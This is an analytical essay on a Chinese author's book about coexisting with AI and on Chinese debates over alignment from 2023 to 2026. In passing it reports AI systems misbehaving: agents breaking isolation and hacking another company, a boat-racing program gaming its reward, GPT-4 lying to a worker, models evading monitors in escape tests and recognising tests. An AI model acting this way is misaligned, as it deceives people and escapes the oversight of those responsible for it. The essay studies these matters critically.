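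The same distinction applies to research on whether alignment is "undecidable". Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way. Gabriel de Melo and colleagues applied this to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), concluding that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. Engineers, however, only have to judge the program they are going to run. The researchers added that people can build aligned systems out of parts already proved to be aligned, and they recommended designs that are certain to stop.

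Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a similar proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). An AI would search for a program and a proof that the program meets a safety specification, and a much simpler program would check the proof. Wan discusses only Tegmark's call for a halt, which he describes as a demand to stop training all large models until people can control AI. The open letter of March 2023 was narrower. Its signatories wanted a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and safeguards that would make AI safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Wan objects that such safeguards can never be 100% successful, but the signatories had not promised that they would be.

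Wolfram could fairly reply that the pattern at the edge of Rule 30 is easy to prove because it involves only cells, whereas harm involves people and nobody has a formula for it. A proof about a program also covers only the world described in its specification. An AI confined tightly enough for a proof may be of little use, and once it can write to people or run code on the internet, its effects spread through a system far too complicated to specify. The gap in the isolation of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how easily that can happen. This reply rules out any complete guarantee of good behaviour, but narrower guarantees are still possible, such as that a program cannot open a certain connection, and they might prevent the worst outcomes.

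### Asimov's laws

Wan makes the same case against science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or stand by while one comes to harm. It must obey people unless that breaks the first law, and it may protect itself unless that breaks either of the first two.

Wan asks whether such a robot could refuse to work on a violent film, or to help arrest a criminal. The laws let the robot decide what counts as harm, which goes against his rule that AI predicts and people judge. He adds that governments care most about AI for weapons, and that the users of those weapons won't follow Asimov's laws. Like any written rules, the laws must also have gaps. Many of Asimov's own stories are about these gaps. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot given a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool keeps circling the pool, because its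 obedience and its caution balance exactly.

Wan prefers something like a constitution, with provisional rules that people amend as new cases arise. He recognizes that this works only if the AI accepts the amendments. Researchers call that property corrigibility, and achieving it is a central problem of alignment. Wan raises it in one sentence, then gives up on it and tells the reader, in Wolfram's name, to accept fate. Irreducibility alone doesn't justify giving up, because an AI could be unpredictable in most of what it does and still reliably accept correction, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it would.

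### Whether a balance of power follows

Wan expects people and AI to keep each other in check, and AIs to do the same among themselves, because no AI can do everything. But Rule 30 produces only one of the 128 possible rows of seven cells before its pattern grows wider, and this limit doesn't slow its spread. An AI could likewise overpower people without being able to do everything. It would have to be better than them at a few things that decide conflicts, such as breaking into computers, making money and persuading people.

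Equal complexity does not help either, because systems that can eventually compute the same things may do so at very different speeds. Given enough memory and time, an old home computer can run the same chess program as a supercomputer, but the supercomputer would be expected to win a timed match.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has long argued that you can't predict the moves of a much stronger chess player, but you can predict who will win. He and Wolfram debated AI risk for about four hours on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in November 2024, and spent much of that time on what it means for a machine to want something. Chess suits Yudkowsky's argument because it has fixed rules and a single goal. One could reply on Wolfram's behalf that the world has neither, so there may be no such thing as being best at it. Even so, some contests within the world,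 such as those over electricity or computer chips, may be narrow enough for one side to win.

In 2025, Alberto Hernández-Espinosa, Hector Zenil and colleagues took a position close to Wan's. They offered a proof that full alignment is impossible and recommended keeping a variety of competing AIs, so that people could side with the friendliest. Someone would have to carry out their policy, whereas Wan thinks mathematics already favours a balance. But AIs may work together, as OpenAI's agents did, instead of checking each other.

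Wan partly recognizes the difficulty. He admits that rival AIs might balance one another like gods walking the earth, while people could only beg them for favours. To avoid this, he wants people to keep the important jobs, and he says irreducibility ensures there will always be new work. Even if that's true, people wouldn't necessarily do the new work better than AI.

He also compares AI to natural hazards such as earthquakes and volcanoes, which people cannot control but have learned to live with, and to cars, which people use despite the accidents. But a capable AI could look for weaknesses in the safeguards against it, which an earthquake cannot do. Nature's balance also doesn't protect any particular species, and most species that ever lived are extinct. And people responded to car accidents by introducing seat belts and driving tests.

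### Where an AI's values come from

Wan asks what an AI could put first if not people. One answer is whatever its training rewarded. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players on average. The program had no history or culture, but it still developed an aim that nobody had chosen for it.

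Wan's own premise should lead him to expect this. Someone who writes Rule 30 chooses its one line of logic but not the pattern it produces. If a complex system can always surprise its makers, its values may surprise them too, in which case AI's lack of a history offers no protection.

In the afterword, finished in March 2024, Wan declares support for effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that opposes restraints on technological progress. He contrasts it with effective altruism, which tries to calculate how to do the most good and which he considers conservative and hostile to new technology. According to Wan, followers of e/acc believe that the universe favours an ever faster increase of entropy, or disorder, and that people have a duty to build superintelligence soon because it would serve that tendency. Wan finds this a little far-fetched but closer to evolution than the altruists'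 view. It contradicts his argument a year earlier that values come from human history and not from mathematics, because if that is true, a tendency in physics cannot create a duty. Building superintelligence quickly would also make it harder to coexist with, since people would not have the thousands of years they had to get used to nature.

### Evidence on oversight in 2026

In one of Wan's last examples, researchers hid a sentence about pizza in a long text about technology and start-ups, then asked Claude 3 about pizza. It answered correctly and added that the sentence looked out of place and might be a joke or a test. Wan saw a hint of awakening. The example matters more for control than he noticed, because a model that can recognize a test may behave better in tests than elsewhere.

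In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

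Two months later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that one important method of oversight was weakening. The method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In the institute's tests, recent models told to escape from weak simulated enclosures more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute judged that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

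Both findings support Wan's view that control over AI is incomplete, though they rest on tests of particular models, not a theorem. METR's finding also suggests that his balance of power may be temporary. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are still limited, the balance depends on limits that developers are working to remove.

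## How Chinese readers and media received these ideas (2023 to 2026)

The listeners' questions that Wan reprints with his answers are the best direct evidence of how they received the column. The first 211 pages of the book, which cover how GPT works, what it may do to society and whether people can control it, include 21 of these questions. None is about losing control of AI. Four are about careers or children's education, two about China's position in AI, two about companionship, one about consciousness and one about economic planning. The other eleven range from search advertising to predicting the lottery.

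Wan chose which questions to print, so the counts don't show what listeners asked about most. He printed no questions after the two chapters arguing that nobody can fully control AI. After the chapter on the new church he printed one, from a listener who wondered whether a child growing up around AGI might develop a super-brain. Perhaps his listeners weren't worried, or perhaps he left out questions from those who were.

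Parents wanted practical advice. One asked how a child can develop freely and still do well at school. Wan suggested that if 70% effort earns 80 or 90 marks and full effort earns only five more, the extra effort isn't worth it. But Chinese universities select mainly on exam scores, so five marks can decide whether a student gets a place.

In the question that comes closest to the subject of control, a listener asks how anyone could tell a conscious AI from one that people merely mistake for a person. Wan says nobody knows, and imagines a robot housekeeper that stops obeying its owner and runs away. He says this wouldn't prove it was conscious, because its makers may have told it to protect itself, and it may have calculated that it had to escape to do so. Alignment researchers worry about this kind of case, in which a harmless-looking instruction leads a machine to resist its owner, but Wan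 uses it only to rule out a test of consciousness. He finds a better sign in the film *Ex Machina*, when a robot that has already escaped closes her eyes to enjoy the sunlight with nobody watching, though he adds that a manufacturer could program that too.

### Whether AI makes a planned economy possible

Two listeners, Ming and 70man, ask whether a society that AI coordinates and predicts accurately would be a planned economy with better plans, and whether AI favours the concentration of power. Their questions follow a chapter in which Wan describes insurers that might take 25% off the premiums of customers who let a device in their kitchen record their deep-frying.

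Wan replies that some internet bosses were completely wrong when they said a few years earlier that AI would allow a return to planning. He probably means Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who predicted in 2016 that big data would give planning a larger role. Wan thinks the essence of a planned economy is command, not prediction. A mill owner who expects blue to be fashionable next year and makes more blue cloth is making a bet, and loses money if it fails. Under a plan, the state tells the mill how much blue cloth to make and fixes the price. Wan borrows the economist Frank Knight's idea that markets are uncertain because people's desires are uncertain. AI can help a business bet on those desires, but Wan thinks planners wouldn't even try to find out what people will want.

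This is a good answer about planning, but it leaves out the question about power. An insurer that adjusts your premium can steer the behaviour of millions of people without giving orders. Wan ends the chapter by predicting that AI will guide people towards good behaviour without their having to think about the numbers. Elsewhere he describes a scheme, patented by Amazon, to send customers goods they have not ordered but that AI predicts they will like. The scheme differs from a plan because customers could return the goods. The listeners' worry therefore depends on whether people can still refuse, and what they lose by refusing.

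### ChatGPT's absence from mainland China

Another listener, Zhou Yi, points out that people in China cannot use ChatGPT directly. He asks whether the country will fall behind in everything and end up at the mercy of its rivals if no Chinese model of equal strength appears for a long time.

Wan answers that OpenAI offers ChatGPT in most countries, including India, but not in mainland China, and that this benefits a few companies but hurts China. Baidu's model was still weaker than GPT-4 when the book went to press, and Chinese applications would suffer if everyone had to wait for Baidu. He quotes the Tang poet Du Fu's line that if you draw a bow you should draw a strong one, and says the Chinese people deserve the best AI. But he doesn't expect China to stay behind, because about half the talent in large models is Chinese, much of it at American companies and universities.

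Wan leaves out the Chinese government's part in limiting access to ChatGPT. Nikkei Asia reported in February 2023 that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to it. An author with a mainland publisher has reasons to say little about that. The restriction also affected how readers could respond to the book. Wan had not felt how powerful GPT-3 was until he could try it, and many of his readers had not been able to try ChatGPT.

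Zhou's worst fear soon looked exaggerated. Asia Society's *Two Years into the AI Boom* (2025) is the English transcript of a podcast for general listeners, released that January. Its guest, the science blogger Muyao, describes how DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that began as a trading firm, had trained an internationally competitive model with far fewer chips than people thought necessary. He says nobody expected that two years earlier.

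### Love, lying and the Adventists

The name of one of Wan's three camps, the Adventists, was in use outside his column. A host of the podcast recalls that after an episode in spring 2023, a friend described Muyao as an AI Adventist. Muyao says people used to sort each other into Adventists and sceptics, but that there is nothing left to be sceptical about. Muyao seems to use the word to mean little more than someone who believes AI will change the world, whereas Wan uses it for someone who expects AI or its owners to rule over people.

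Muyao is much gloomier than Wan. He says the only path left for humanity is self-destruction, although he considers a third world war a more realistic worry than AI. When the other host, Ruo Han, mentions research in which models pretended to share human goals while misleading people, Muyao replies that he doesn't believe GPT can lie yet. He thinks whether a later model lies will depend on the safeguards its makers build in. Wan's readers already knew of a counterexample, in which GPT-4 lied to the worker who solved its CAPTCHA. Wan would also deny that safeguards can settle whether a model lies.

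More of the conversation is about love than about lying. Ruo Han describes turning to ChatGPT late at night after an argument with a partner and finding it comforting. Two of Wan's listeners had asked whether people would come to prefer such companions. Wan thought not, because rich men in imperial China could buy concubines and servants who were more obedient than their wives, but mostly did not love them more. He argued that people do not grow deeply attached to what they can replace. This may not hold for an AI that remembers years of someone's life, since a new one would have to start from nothing.

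### Scientists on control

Some of China's leading AI scientists had been warning the public about controlling AI since before ChatGPT. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reviews the views of three of them, drawing mostly on Chinese-language sources, including many speeches to audiences in China.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, holds the views closest to Wan's. He thinks people cannot make machines both intelligent and completely obedient. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control only when robots approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". Wan concludes from a similar premise that people should accept their fate, but Zhang recommends rigorous testing, supervision of the whole process from research to use, and laws against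 deliberate misuse.

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which Wan dismissed. In 2021, he and six colleagues had published a paper on the dangers of AGI and how to defend against them. He later said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. Logogram notes that his academy has not produced much safety research. Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, has acted more consistently. He says AI safety should advance at the same rate as ability, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

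### Liu Chao's shared values

Liu Chao, a neuroscientist at Beijing Normal University, wrote about alignment for *Guangming Daily*, a Communist Party newspaper, in June 2023. He says his manuscript, *From "Values Calibration" to "Shared Values Calibration"* (Liu, 2023), differs significantly from the published version.

In the manuscript, Liu gives a non-mathematical reason for doubting that people can control AI. They have published online their plans for controlling it and their ideas about how it might escape, and a strong AI could read all of this. In myths, the creator keeps control partly because his creatures do not know how he made them. Liu thinks only a lone hero who told nobody, like one in *The Three-Body Problem*, could now hide a safeguard from AI.

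However, knowing how a safeguard works is not always enough to defeat it. Cryptographers, for example, publish their ciphers and keep only the keys secret. Liu's argument is stronger for tests, which a model may recognize because it has read about them.

Liu also doubts that developers can make AI safe by training bad values out of it. To refuse a request to fill a sugar bottle with arsenic and put it in the cupboard, an AI has to understand why someone might want that. Malicious people can easily use an AI that doesn't understand malice.

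Wan expects people to go on choosing society's direction because AI has to borrow its values from them. Liu thinks that human-centred aims, even the survival of human civilisation, would not persuade an AI. He therefore wants people to negotiate with AI over values that both could accept, and proposes exploring, changing and creating as those values. He suggests measuring how far each person does these things and judging their behaviour by the result. This measure would offer little to anyone with a low score, and Liu doesn't explain what people could bargain with once AI was much stronger than them.

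Both men look for something that only people can supply. Liu suggests that human emotion may be a source of true randomness, but admits nobody has shown this. Wan says people exist to create surprises, because an AI trained only on the output of other AIs would stop improving.

In 2025 the philosopher Zhao Tingyang warned against aligning AI with human nature. Wan, in contrast, finds it reassuring that AI can learn values only from people.

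### "A pseudo-concept"

In 2026 Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the internet company Tencent's research institute, made the most direct Chinese attack on value alignment, calling it a pseudo-concept. He had defended the idea two years earlier. He argues that there is no single set of values to copy into a machine. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that ultimate values such as liberty, equality and security conflict and can't be measured on a common scale, and Wang thinks no engineer can remove that conflict. He also objects that a few companies on the American west coast write down values on behalf of all humanity, which he calls "value ghostwriting".

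Wan's definition is vulnerable to this, since it refers to the values of mainstream society without saying which society or who decides. Wang's next argument also weakens the coexistence thesis. He says AI also aligns people, because those who talk to it every day absorb its standards. He reports that teachers see pupils' essays growing more like ChatGPT's and call the result "reheated humans". If AI is already changing what people value, people cannot simply set its direction from outside.

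Wang compares much alignment work to airport security checks that calm passengers without stopping terrorists. He wants open deliberation instead, in which companies disclose who drafted their models' values and how much they spend on alignment. Wan had also said that people should revise the rules for AI through discussion as new cases arise, but he didn't ask who would take part.

Wang's argument works much better against the idea of universal values than against safety research. People can agree that an AI should not break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, without first settling what fairness means. Wang wants to keep the word "superintelligence" out of public debate and concentrate on problems that people can observe now. His English translator, Zilan Qian, objects that AI moves too fast for governments to wait until a danger has appeared. She also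 finds that Chinese commentators often treat companies' safety promises as a way of making money, citing state media commentary on the July attack as an example.

### China's 2023 rules and the meaning of alignment

Companies in China had a legal reason to care about a model's values after the country's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and take steps against discrimination. They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, report it and correct the model, for instance by further training. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt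 research kept within a laboratory. They do not address AI that escapes or resists its operators.

These rules may have made alignment easier to understand as conformity to social values than as the prevention of a takeover. A Chinese company had to make its chatbot conform before offering it to the public, but no rule required the company to show that the model would accept correction. Wan's definition fits this pattern, as does Wang's essay, which is mostly about whose ethics a model should express.

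The timing only weakly supports the hypothesis. Wan wrote in May 2023, three months before the rules took effect, although regulators had published a draft in April with a similar requirement. His immediate source was Sutskever, who was speaking to an American audience. American users also experienced alignment mainly as a chatbot's manners and refusals.

Other Chinese writers readily used the second meaning. Huang's paper on AGI came out two years before the rules, and Liu began his manuscript with the catastrophes that strong AI might cause. Even Wang's history of alignment includes the thought experiment of a machine that turns humanity into paperclips. Chinese officials used both meanings too. Under a technical standard that accompanied the rules in February 2024, providers must test for risks that include violations of socialist values, but they should also be wary of AI that might deceive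 people or copy itself.

A fair test would compare popular Chinese articles on alignment from before and after April 2023 with English ones from the same months. If the English articles focused on manners just as much, the rules would explain little of that focus in the Chinese ones. In Wan's case, Sutskever's remarks about tact are the simpler explanation.
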